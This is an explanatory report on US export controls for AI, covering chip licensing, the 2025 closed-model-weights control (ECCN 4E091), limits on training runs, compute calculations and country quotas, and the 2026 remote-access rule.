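# Controlling AI model weights or controlling training runs in US export policy

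## Chips, training runs and weights: where export law can intervene

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the advanced chips that companies use to build artificial intelligence (AI). It aims to keep foreign military and intelligence services, especially China's, from developing their own advanced AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

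The most valuable product of an AI data center is a file that holds a trained model. So besides restricting chip exports, the government can restrict where trained models go or the large computations that produce them. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule that restricted the movement of models, but never enforced it. In November 2026, the agency removed that restriction and limited the computing that overseas data centers may supply to companies from China and certain other countries.

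### One model, from chip to customer

In a hypothetical case, an American company designs a chip for AI work, and a factory in Taiwan makes it. A data-center operator in Malaysia buys several thousand of these chips, wires them together and rents out the computing power. One client, a developer of language models, rents the whole site for three months.

The developer starts with a design, written in computer code, for a program that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Before training, the outputs are gibberish. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) (the 2025 framework from here on) describes training as feeding the program large quantities of data while an optimization algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts numbers inside the program to improve those outputs. These numbers are the model weights.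 A training run is the computation that sets the weights, or any later computation that adjusts them further, for instance to make the model better at writing software.

After three months the developer has a file of weights. The file is usually worth more than the model's design, because developers often publish their designs, and a rival can often reconstruct an unpublished one more easily than it could train new weights. Anyone who has the file can run and modify the model without repeating the original training run, though doing so still requires chips.

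The developer then decides how other people will use the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights private, and customers usually send requests over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return answers. Someone in Japan can therefore use a closed-weight model without holding its weights. The weights may still go abroad, because a developer with many foreign customers may want copies on servers near them.

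### Where the government can step in

Export law can first intervene when the chips are shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia. A chip is a physical object with a seller, a buyer and a delivery address, and BIS can block its shipment. The 2022 and 2023 controls apply mainly at this stage.

Once the chips are in Malaysia, the training run becomes the point to control. A Beijing company can use the chips by logging in from China, without taking delivery of any. To stop this kind of remote access, a government has to forbid or license runs above some size, or limit how much computing the data center may supply to such a client. BIS gave this loophole as its reason for the November 2026 rule. In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency described the aim as bringing the treatment of remote access into line with existing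 controls on physical shipment.

Export law can intervene for the last time when the finished weights are transferred. The government can require a license before a developer copies them to a server in another country or gives them to a foreign partner. BIS did so in the 2025 framework by creating a new export classification, ECCN 4E091, for the most advanced closed weights. It judged that weights were at greater risk of diversion than chips, because a thief who obtains a weights file can copy it and send it anywhere immediately.

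Everyday use by customers comes after all of this. BIS's 2025 framework placed no new restrictions on using a model through an application or a programming interface.

### The export law that the comparison needs

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, sort goods, software and technology into classes, each identified by an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 4E091. Where a license requirement applies, anyone who wants to send an item of a given class to a given destination or recipient must first apply to BIS for a license. The requirement can cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, including a change in the item's user or use. If the Malaysian operator sold its chips to a buyer in Malaysia, the sale could need a US license.

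BIS normally sets license requirements in public rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS can also require a single company to get a license by sending it a private letter, if BIS finds that an activity may involve weapons of mass destruction.

A license exception is a standing permission that lets any transaction meeting its conditions go ahead without an application. Under the 2025 framework, companies from eighteen allied and partner destinations, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could have received the most advanced chips this way after certifying that they would follow certain conditions.

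If no exception applies, the outcome largely depends on how BIS reviews the application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the license unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts. BIS can change the review policy while keeping the license requirement, as it did in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on certain conditions.

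Export rules are strictest for the countries of concern, which are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations), including China. For advanced chips, the license requirement depends on where the company receiving them is headquartered as well as where they are shipped. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licenses for advanced chips meant for any company that is headquartered in a country of concern or whose ultimate parent is. Exporters therefore need a license to send these chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia.

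Most license requirements depend on what an item is and where it is going. An end-use control depends on what someone will do with the item, and it can cover items that appear on no list. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) warned exporters that, under such controls, they might need a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center if they knew that the operator would use the chips to train models for parties from countries of concern and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The knowledge requirement is the weak point of any such control, because BIS has to show what an exporter knew, even though it forbids exporters to deliberately avoid finding out.

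US export law reaches chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign factories make with US technology. In the 2025 framework, BIS extended the rule for advanced chips to every destination in the world. This extension is one of the few parts of the framework still in effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

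SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that export law can treat a model as software or as technology, and that international standards generally control both through their connection to a listed item, such as a weapon. Software must be specially designed or modified for the item, and technology must be required for it. A general-purpose language model fits neither test well, which helps explain why BIS wrote a new classification when it wanted to control such models.

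The most important exclusion for this comparison covers "published" material, meaning unclassified software or technology that its owner has made available to the public with no restriction on passing it further. Such material falls outside the regulations. Posting it on a public website is enough, according to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the provision. The reason is practical, since a license can keep a file from a foreign buyer only while that buyer has no other way of getting it. BIS followed the same practice in 2025 and required no license for open weights. The exclusion is still a choice, and the government has made exceptions to it. Some encryption software stays under control after publication, and so do files that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a firearm. Publishing a model removes its weights from the export rules but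 does not change the controls on the chips that trained it.

### Operations and TPP

The rules use different units for the size of a training run and the power of a chip. A training run's size is the total number of operations it carries out, meaning arithmetic steps, mostly multiplications and additions. For the largest models, people write this total as a power of ten, such as 10^26, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

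Total processing performance, or TPP, measures how fast a chip can work. It is the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. Chips generally process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by the length puts the different rates on a common scale. A data center's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs.

To get from TPP to a rate, divide by the bit length. At 16-bit precision, a common format for training:

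peak rate in trillions of operations per second = TPP ÷ 16

total operations = peak rate × utilization × running time in seconds

Utilization is the share of the peak rate that the run achieves. It is always well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

A data center with 1,000,000 TPP has a peak rate of 1,000,000 ÷ 16 = 62,500 trillion operations per second, or 6.25 × 10^16. At 40% utilization, it performs 2.5 × 10^16 operations per second. A 90-day run lasts 7,776,000 seconds, so it performs about 1.9 × 10^23 operations.

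BIS's top class of AI chips begins at 4,800 TPP, or lower for chips that pack their performance densely. A data center with a million TPP would therefore hold about 208 chips rated at 4,800. A training run of 10^26 operations in the same 90 days would need roughly 514 million TPP.

A rule that gives its limit in TPP does not fix the size of a training run. TPP measures speed, so a developer with half the chips can, at least in principle, run them for twice as long. A developer who trains with 8-bit numbers can also get up to twice as many operations out of the same TPP.

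### The main events

- October 7, 2022: BIS announces license requirements for sending advanced chips, and certain equipment for making them, to China.
- October 2023: with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency revises the chip thresholds and covers more destinations, as well as companies from countries of concern wherever they operate.
- January 2025: BIS issues the 2025 framework, which combines a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips with the new control on closed weights.
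- May 13, 2025: two days before companies have to comply, BIS tells its officials not to enforce the framework, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).
- June 12, 2026: the government orders the developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026); the Commerce Department lifts the restrictions by June 30, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
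- November 19, 2026: BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) takes effect, rescinding the 2025 framework, deleting ECCN 4E091 and adding an end-use control on data centers that supply large volumes of computing to companies from countries of concern.

The November 2026 documents use "super intelligence" or "SI" where earlier ones use "artificial intelligence" or "AI". An executive order changed the government's vocabulary, but the terms mean the same thing.

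### A product and an activity

A weights control requires a license to move trained weights to a foreign place or person. It applies only to weights that already exist. If the Beijing company in the example cannot get an American developer's weights, a weights control alone would not stop it from training its own model.

A training limit is any rule that forbids large training runs or requires a license for them, whether directly or by capping the computing available. It regulates the activity of training by setting who may carry out a computation of a given size. The limit applies before a file of model weights exists, and it does not cover a file that someone has already bought, copied or stolen.

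BIS has no general power over what a foreign company computes. It can regulate a training run in Malaysia only through the American technology in the chips or the Americans who help with the work. So an American limit on foreign training has to be a condition on chips, and chips that train models can also run finished ones. BIS acknowledged this in the November 2026 rule, which it justified by the danger that countries of concern could train or run advanced models. A cap on computing volume therefore limits running finished models as well as training new ones.

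BIS designed the 2025 weights control as an addition to chip licensing, and the 2026 computing restriction extends that licensing. Policymakers choosing between the two are therefore deciding what to add to controls on chip shipments.

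## How the 2025 control on closed weights worked

ECCN 4E091, the entry that created the weights control, fills about a page of the 2025 framework. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also explained the control in the preamble, the commentary published with the rule. The entry and the preamble conflict in several places, most seriously over the open-model exemption, which freed some closed models from the control based on a comparison with the best published model. Where a preamble and a regulation differ, the regulation binds exporters. BIS never enforced the framework, so no exporter had to find out how officials would have read the text. Morrison Foerster says that from May 2025 on, it was unclear which parts of the framework were still valid. The November 2026 rule ended that uncertainty for weights by removing the entry.

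### What the entry covered

The heading of ECCN 4E091 reads "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" Parameters are any values a model learns in training, and BIS treats the word as another name for model weights. The entry does not cover the model's design or the code that runs it.

The first digit of an ECCN gives the subject, and the letter gives the type of item. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS classed weights as technology rather than software. Listing weights by name also avoided the problem of fit that SIPRI describes, since an exporter only needed to know how many operations were used to train the model.

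The control covered only closed weights, although the entry's heading does not contain the word "closed", because published material falls outside the export regulations. A note to the entry repeated this for models. The test for publication is strict. If a developer had given its weights to fifty universities under a contract that forbade them to share the file, the weights would still have been controlled, because the public could not get them and the universities could not pass them on.

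### Counting the operations

BIS counted the operations in pre-training (the long first run on general data) and in all later training, including fine-tuning (a shorter run that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose). It did not count the work of collecting and curating the data.

The entry includes a worked example for a simple model with one layer and N weights. To process one piece of training data, the model performs a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and for a data set of D pieces:

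total operations = 6 × N × D

By this formula, a model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), because 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 is just over 10^26.

With only this formula, developers could easily have used distillation to get around the threshold. A developer could train a very large model, have it write a great deal of text, and train a second model on that text with far fewer than 10^26 operations. The second model might be nearly as good as the first, yet the control would not cover its weights. BIS therefore added a rule on data that comes from other models. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer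 had to add the operations used to train it too.

Suppose a developer trains a new model with 4 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of them on unpublished text from an older closed model. Training the older model took 7 × 10^25 operations, and generating the text took another 10^24. All three figures count toward the new model's total, which is 1.11 × 10^26, so its weights are controlled. If the older model had been open-weight, its training would not have counted, the total would have been 4.1 × 10^25, and the new model's weights would not have been controlled. They would also not have been controlled if the developer had published the text or used it for less than a tenth of the training.

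BIS anticipated some attempts to get around the 10% limit. Different versions of one model counted as a single source, so a developer could not split the text among several fine-tuned copies. If several closed models supplied the data, only the training of the largest one counted. No operation counted twice, even if two source models shared an ancestor.

### Who could receive controlled weights

Any export, reexport or in-country transfer of controlled weights needed a license, whatever the destination. The exceptions depended mainly on where the company receiving the weights had its headquarters. BIS listed the United States and eighteen partners, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were not on the list.

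BIS made License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), a standing permission that also covered advanced chips, available to companies from the listed places. No other license exception covered weights. A developer could use AIA to send controlled weights to such a company anywhere outside the countries of concern if the facility storing them met certain security conditions. An American developer could therefore have put a copy on its own servers in Malaysia to serve customers there. Recipients of weights did not have to sign the certification that BIS required of chip buyers. The deadline for meeting the security conditions was January 15, 2026, eight months after the framework's main compliance date as reported by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

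Eligibility for AIA depended on the recipient, not the exporter. An American developer could not use the exception to send weights to an Indian company, even at its Berlin office. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, instead described AIA as allowing exports by companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries.

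| Headquarters of the company receiving the weights | Where the weights would go | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|---|
| United States or a listed partner | Anywhere abroad except a country of concern | No application, if the facility met the security conditions |
| United States or a listed partner | A country of concern | A license |
| Anywhere else | Any foreign country, including a listed partner | A license, with a presumption of denial |

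BIS described its review of license applications in three different ways. The preamble first stated a presumption of denial for every application involving controlled weights. A few pages later, it limited that presumption to destinations off the list and stated a presumption of approval for those on it, which is also how the National Law Review summarized the policy. The regulation itself presumed denial only for end users whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed places. This difference affects the middle row of the table. An American company applying to send weights to its own office in Beijing would have faced a presumption of denial under the preamble, but no presumption either way under the regulation.

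When a company in the United States shows controlled technology to a foreign national, the law generally treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Leading AI developers employ many foreign researchers, and without an exemption they would have needed licenses to let them handle the weights. BIS exempted the "permanent regular employees", of any nationality, of companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a listed place. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American developer could work on the weights without a license, but the exemption did not cover a visiting academic from India. The government's June 2026 order to Anthropic instead distinguished between people by nationality.

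### Models trained outside the United States

A control on American weights alone would have missed models trained abroad, even on American chips. BIS closed this gap with a new foreign direct product rule, modeled on the one for chips. It treated the data center as the factory, the chips and servers as the factory's "major components", and the weights as its product. If the chips were advanced ones subject to US export law and training used at least 10^26 operations, the weights also came under US law, wherever the training took place.

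Suppose a Brazilian developer uses such chips to train a closed model in São Paulo with 2 × 10^26 operations. It needs no license to keep the weights in its own data center and run the model there. To give a copy to another Brazilian company or a Chilean partner, it needs a US license, and BIS will presume denial. But it can send the weights to a French company's data center in São Paulo under License Exception AIA, if that site meets the security conditions.

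The rule also applied to Chinese companies. If a Beijing firm trained a closed model of this size on rented chips in Malaysia, copying the weights to Beijing would have been a reexport to a country of concern, and BIS would have reviewed the license application with a presumption of denial. But ECCN 4E091 did not stop the firm from leaving the weights in Malaysia and sending requests to the model from Beijing.

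A foreign model covered by the rule stayed covered after fine-tuning or quantization, which shrinks the file by storing each weight with fewer digits. This was true even if the developer did the later training on chips outside US jurisdiction. The rule did not cover a model trained from the start on such chips. BIS thought this case unlikely because, in its view, nobody could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology.

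The text of this rule contains a drafting error. For the review of license applications, it refers readers to the policy for chips, under which BIS would approve shipments to most countries up to an allocation. That allocation is measured in TPP, which a weights file doesn't have. BIS made clear in the preamble that it meant the review policy for weights.

### What needed no license

ECCN 4E091 required a developer to get a license before sending a model's weights abroad or giving a foreign person access to them. It did not restrict training. A developer in the United States could have trained a model using 10^27 operations without telling BIS, moved the weights between American data centers, and sold the model's answers to customers in Tokyo.

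BIS worried that foreign-owned clients would receive the weights from training runs on American soil. It therefore added a new "red flag", one of the warning signs that should prompt an exporter to make inquiries. The red flag applied to cloud providers that helped train a model above the threshold for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed places. The provider was to ask whether the client intended to export the model. The training run could go ahead either way, but if the client did intend to export the model, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the client to do so before the export. A provider that ignored the red flag risked a charge of aiding and abetting a violation.

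The framework also limited training, through conditions on chip recipients. Companies that received chips under License Exception AIA had to certify that they would not rent them to clients headquartered outside the listed places for training models in the 4E091 class, unless BIS authorized it. Data-center operators that BIS had approved in advance to receive large numbers of chips also needed its authorization to train such models outside the listed places or for clients from elsewhere. A Malaysian operator with this status could not have hosted the Beijing firm's run without that authorization, although ECCN 4E091 did not forbid it. The operator could still have rented out computing for running finished models.

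Publishing a model's weights didn't need a license either, however many operations had gone into training it. An American developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations needed a license to send the weights to a single company in India, but not to post them on a public website. BIS made this intent explicit in the conditions for approved data centers, which said they did not apply to the intentional publication of weights, data or code.

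### The open-model exemption

BIS also wanted to exempt some closed weights, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. It wrote in the preamble that it would not require a license for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". A developer would thus compare its model's capabilities with those of the most powerful open-weight model.

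Note 2 to ECCN 4E091, the binding version, requires a different comparison. Someone first has to identify the most advanced published model, using "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", meaning a combined score on standard tests. They then have to estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. A closed model is exempt if its training took fewer operations than this estimate.

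M may be smaller than the number of operations that went into the open model. If the open model's developer spent 5 × 10^26 operations, but published methods could produce an equal one with 3 × 10^26, M is 3 × 10^26. The capability of the closed model plays no part. And since the entry covers nothing below 10^26 in the first place, Note 2 has an effect only when M is above that. Together, the heading and Note 2 amount to one condition:

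closed weights are controlled if training operations ≥ the larger of 10^26 and M

ArentFox Schiff, in *The Parting Blow*, accordingly described the threshold as one that could float upward with published models.

Suppose that M is 5 × 10^24 because the developers of the best open model found a way to train it with little compute and published their method. Note 2 then exempts no models, since closed models trained with fewer than M operations were never controlled. Now suppose that a closed model is weaker than the open one, but its developer trained it inefficiently, using 2 × 10^26 operations. BIS promised in the preamble to exempt such a model, but under Note 2 its weights still need a license, even though anyone can download the better open model.

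If M is instead 3 × 10^26, every closed model trained with fewer operations than that is exempt, including the wasteful one. The exemption also covers a closed model that used 2 × 10^26 operations much better than published methods allow and outperforms every open model. BIS wanted to keep the weights of such a model from spreading. The case is plausible because BIS observed in the preamble that developers of closed models were getting more capability out of the same computation through methods they kept to themselves.

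| Closed model | "Less powerful" test in the preamble | Note 2 with M = 5 × 10^24 | Note 2 with M = 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations, weaker than the best open model | Free | Controlled | Free |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, stronger than the best open model | Controlled | Controlled | Free |
| 4 × 10^26 operations, weaker than the best open model | Free | Controlled | Controlled |
| 4 × 10^26 operations, stronger than the best open model | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |

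The two tests give different answers in four of the eight comparisons, and the errors go in both directions. An operations test has a practical advantage because a developer knows from its own records how many operations it used, while capability rankings depend on the choice of benchmarks. But Note 2 also depends on benchmarks, through M. And it doesn't fit BIS's reason for the exemption well, which was about what a thief could get elsewhere for free. That depends on how good the open model is, not on how many operations it would take to train.

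To give exporters certainty, BIS added another sentence to Note 2, saying that M "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Without it, progress in training methods could have brought exempt models back under control. If M stood at 3 × 10^26 and someone published a method that needed half as many operations, M would have dropped to 1.5 × 10^26, and a model of 2 × 10^26 operations that a developer had already sent abroad would have been controlled again. With the added sentence, M stays at 3 × 10^26. The sentence does not raise M, however. If open models improve through training methods that need fewer operations, M can remain below 10^26 indefinitely, and the exemption never takes effect.

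It probably had no effect in January 2025 either. BIS wrote at the time that it knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10^26 operations. If the best open model was trained on fewer operations than that, and its developers used published methods, M was also below the threshold.

### Models built on published ones

Many companies take an open-weight model, train it further on their own data and keep the result to themselves. Note 1 let them export the resulting weights freely as long as the additional training stayed within an allowance. BIS gave two figures for it. In the preamble, the allowance is 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of M, whichever is higher. In the entry, the first number is 2.5 × 10^25. The entry is binding, and its figure also fits better, since it is exactly a quarter of the 10^26 threshold:

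allowance = the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 and M ÷ 4

If M is 5 × 10^24, a quarter of it is only 1.25 × 10^24, so the allowance is the fixed 2.5 × 10^25. If M is 3 × 10^26, the allowance rises to 7.5 × 10^25. A company could then add 6 × 10^25 operations to an open model of 3 × 10^26 and export the result without a license, even though the total of 3.6 × 10^26 is above M. It would need a license if it added 8 × 10^25.

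The fixed allowance in Note 1 had a limited effect because the entry's heading covered only models whose total training reached 10^26 operations. A company that added 4 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 exceeded the allowance, but its total of 7 × 10^25 was too small for the control to apply. The allowance therefore made a difference only for open models trained with at least 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

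### Who was to judge

An exporter could count the operations used to train its own model, but it could not look up M. In the preamble, BIS wrote that the AI Safety Institute, a body within the Commerce Department that tested AI models, would work with the Department of Energy to determine which closed models were less powerful than the best open one. Under Note 2, however, the exporter could either submit a classification request to BIS or classify its model itself, relying on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the institute and the Energy Department, if any had been published.

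Read literally, this let exporters classify their own models only if the government had published guidance or an opinion they could cite; otherwise, they had to ask BIS. The law firm ArentFox Schiff joked that classifying one's own model this way might cause headaches or nightmares, and pointed readers to the classification request.

BIS would have faced the same difficulties as the exporter. The framework does not name the benchmarks, explain how to combine their scores, or give a value for M. Note 2 calls for an "aggregate" of benchmarks, while the provision on classification requests calls for an "average". That provision also leaves out the most efficient published methods. If an open model had used far more operations in training than it needed to, an exporter following the provision might have taken the actual number of operations as M and arrived at a higher threshold than Note 2 allowed.

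## Why the 2025 framework controlled weights and did not ban training

Under ECCN 4E091, a developer could train a model of any size, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted where the finished weights could go. In the preamble to the 2025 framework, BIS explained why it wanted to control weights but not why it left large training runs legal. It never mentioned a general ban on such runs as an option, so readers have to infer its reasons. But BIS also constrained training elsewhere in the framework, by limiting who could get enough chips for a large run and what some chip owners could do with them.

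### BIS's case for a weights control

BIS started from the premise that a rival needs an advanced model's weights to copy it. A rival can often find or reconstruct the design, but the weights come only from training on vast amounts of data, with thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more. A foreign government that has everything except the weights cannot use the model.

BIS added that countries of concern could not train their own weights without thousands of advanced chips. The case for the weights control therefore depends on the chip controls, since a Beijing developer that can rent enough chips can train its own model.

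BIS also argued that someone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards more easily than someone who uses it over the internet. Developers of advanced models usually build in these protections to stop a chatbot from helping with, say, a chemical weapon. BIS feared that, without them, a person with the weights could get step-by-step instructions for chemical or biological weapons, or build AI agents that carry out advanced cyberattacks. This is a good reason to treat holding a model differently from using it, but the difference shrinks if users of the online service can also get around the safeguards. BIS did not discuss how well the safeguards worked.

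BIS also argued that a single leak could be permanent. A terrorist organization that obtained a model's weights might keep the model's full capabilities forever, and it would be hard to stop the weights from spreading further because they are so easy to copy. By contrast, a smuggler who wants more chips has to take the risk of smuggling again, and a developer can close an online customer's account.

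BIS required a license for every destination on the grounds that sending advanced models to any foreign country raised the risk of theft, even if the recipient was an approved company in an allied country with strong export controls of its own. For allies, it relied on security conditions at the site where the weights would be stored.

BIS had reasons not to keep all advanced weights in the United States. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the source of most of its powers, treats technological leadership as part of national security and requires continuous evaluation of how controls affect it. BIS concluded that American developers might need to build large clusters of chips abroad and store models there to serve foreign customers well. It also expected foreign companies to find uses for AI that American firms would miss. License Exception AIA allowed for both. Customers elsewhere could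 keep using the models over the internet, with no new restrictions.

The control applied only to the most advanced models because BIS thought it would not work for the rest. Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered comparable ones. BIS considered some of these models' capabilities concerning, but a license requirement could no longer prevent anyone from getting them. Government experts agreed that the next generation, trained with 10^26 operations, would make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS also expected foreign models to keep improving, so it did not expect the control to deny any capability forever. One benefit it listed was time to study each generation's risks and develop protections before the weights spread.

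A fixed threshold of 10^26 does not fit this reasoning well, since the frontier moves. The Bureau of Industry and Security seems to have expected to revise the number. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the press release that accompanied the rule, described the controls as "initially" applying at that level.

BIS measured models by the number of operations used to train them because it saw general agreement that more training computation produces better models. Developers also set a computing budget before training, so they know in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold. But the agreement BIS cited applies to a given model design, and developers of closed models were improving their designs with unpublished methods. BIS promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

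### Why BIS may not have considered a training ban

In the preamble, BIS describes how developers make models and then presents two ways to control the spread of those models: expanding the existing controls on chips and adding new controls on weights. It does not discuss forbidding training runs above a certain size, in the United States or abroad. The following explanations are inferences from the law, officials' statements and outside analysis.

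The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably had no power to impose a general ban on training. The 2018 act authorizes it to regulate exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. In its press release, BIS described its tools as control over the export of goods, software and technology, along with "specific activities of U.S. persons". A company that trains a model in Virginia and keeps it there exports nothing, so a ban on such runs would probably have needed a different legal basis or a new act of Congress. This limit explains why BIS did not ban domestic training, but not why it stopped short of a complete ban abroad, where it could attach conditions to American chips.

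A general ban on training would also have worked against the government's aims. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in the same press release that the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". He wanted the largest runs to happen in those countries, but a general ban would have stopped American runs too. BIS also hoped to study each generation of models before it spread, which it could do only if someone trained them first.

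Enforcement may also have mattered. CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that demand for computing was growing too fast for the United States to keep all AI infrastructure at home. It sees the chip quotas for most countries as an admission that the government could not watch every data center. With fewer spare chips in circulation, fewer could reach China. CSIS uses this argument to explain the quotas, not the absence of a training ban, but it applies to a ban too, because officials enforcing one would have to know what the chips in each data center were computing, while a quota only requires them to count shipments.

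One clause in the framework is weak evidence of a further reason, that BIS may have been reluctant to restrict foreign computing more tightly than American computing. BIS wrote that it would stop approved data-center operators from renting out chips for running finished models only if equivalent restrictions applied to computing in the United States. However, it did not apply this principle to training, and the same paragraph of the framework forbids some large training runs abroad.

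The explanations based on legal power and on the government's aims have the most support because both come from government statements. Neither shows that BIS officials considered and rejected a training ban.

### How the framework restricted training

The framework's direct limits on training were conditions that companies accepted in return for easier access to chips. For example, chip buyers using License Exception AIA had to promise not to help train 4E091 models for companies that were based, or had a parent based, outside the listed places.

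This promise differs between the preamble and the regulation. In the preamble, the buyer promises not to give outsiders cloud access "sufficient to train" such a model, which limits how much computing it can rent to them. In the regulation, the promise covers access "for training" such models, which limits what they can use the computing for. Suppose a German cloud company rents 20,000 top chips to an Indian client that plans only to run finished models. Those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five months, so the company would break the promise in the preamble. It would break the binding promise in the regulation only if the client trained a model of that class. The regulation's limit is harder to check because the cloud company has to find out what its client is doing with the chips.

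Each buyer signed the certification once. The exporter had to send BIS a copy only if the buyer was receiving chips with a combined 253 million TPP. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, those chips would perform 10^26 operations in about six months. BIS did not explain the figure, but it is close to what a single buyer would need to complete a training run of that size in a reasonable time.

The data-center operators that BIS approved in advance faced the strictest limit. They needed authorization to train a 4E091 model even "in part" outside the listed places, so an operator could not avoid the rule by splitting a run between Malaysia and Germany. They also needed authorization to train one for an outsider, wherever the chips were. They could fine-tune an existing 4E091 model if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in its original training.

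These conditions also applied to an approved operator's parent companies and subsidiaries. Read literally, they covered data centers inside the United States. An American cloud company that obtained this status to build in Malaysia would have needed authorization to train a 4E091 model in Virginia for an Indian client. BIS therefore limited some training on American soil, though only for companies that had applied for the status.

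For other American cloud companies, the framework offered only the red flag on training for foreign-owned clients, number 28 on BIS's list. BIS was worried that an American cloud company would help train a model for the American subsidiary of a foreign firm and give the subsidiary the weights, and that the subsidiary would then send them to its parent abroad without a license. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the red flag in these terms. The regulation is broader, since the foreign client does not have to act through an American subsidiary.

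The red flag did not block a training run, even when the client had a Chinese parent company. In such cases, BIS relied on the export control on weights to keep the model in the United States, and on the cloud company to notice the risk.

BIS also limited where approved companies could put their chips. Companies approved to build around the world had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the listed places and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American companies in this group had to keep at least half in the United States. CSIS, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that the United States already had more than half of all AI data-center capacity, and that the listed places together had more than 75%. So for the industry as a whole, the limits mostly preserved the existing distribution.

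### What the chip quotas allowed

BIS set a quota for every country that was neither a listed partner nor a country of concern, a group that included Brazil, India and Malaysia. From 2025 through 2027, each could receive licensed chips totaling 790 million TPP (total processing performance). BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country reached its quota, then refuse them. It could double the quota for a government that gave security assurances. The quota covered the stock of chips, so a country could replace any that failed.

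BIS counted two kinds of supply separately. Any company outside the countries of concern could buy chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. Companies that BIS approved to run data centers in a particular country, called national validated end users, each had a quota there that rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. BIS set these larger quotas about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need.

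CSIS converts the country quota into about 49,900 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would have cost roughly $1.25 billion. It warns that the quota shrinks as chips improve, since it would cover only about 22,000 of the newer B200. But because BIS set the quota in TPP, a country would get about the same peak computing power from either chip. In computing power, the quota shrinks only relative to what developers elsewhere are building.

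To find out how large a training run the country quota allowed, assume 16-bit precision and 40% utilization:

peak rate = 790,000,000 ÷ 16 = 49,375,000 trillion operations per second, or about 4.94 × 10^19

actual rate = 0.4 × 4.94 × 10^19 = about 1.98 × 10^19 operations per second

time for 10^26 operations = 10^26 ÷ (1.98 × 10^19) = about 5.06 million seconds, or 59 days

The same calculation gives these times for the other allowances:

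| Allowance | TPP | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| One company's yearly purchases without a license | 26.9 million | 4.7 years |
| One country's quota, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 59 days |
| One country's quota, doubled | 1.58 billion | 29 days |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 73 days |
| One approved company in one country, late 2026 | 4.273 billion | 11 days |
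| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 9 days |

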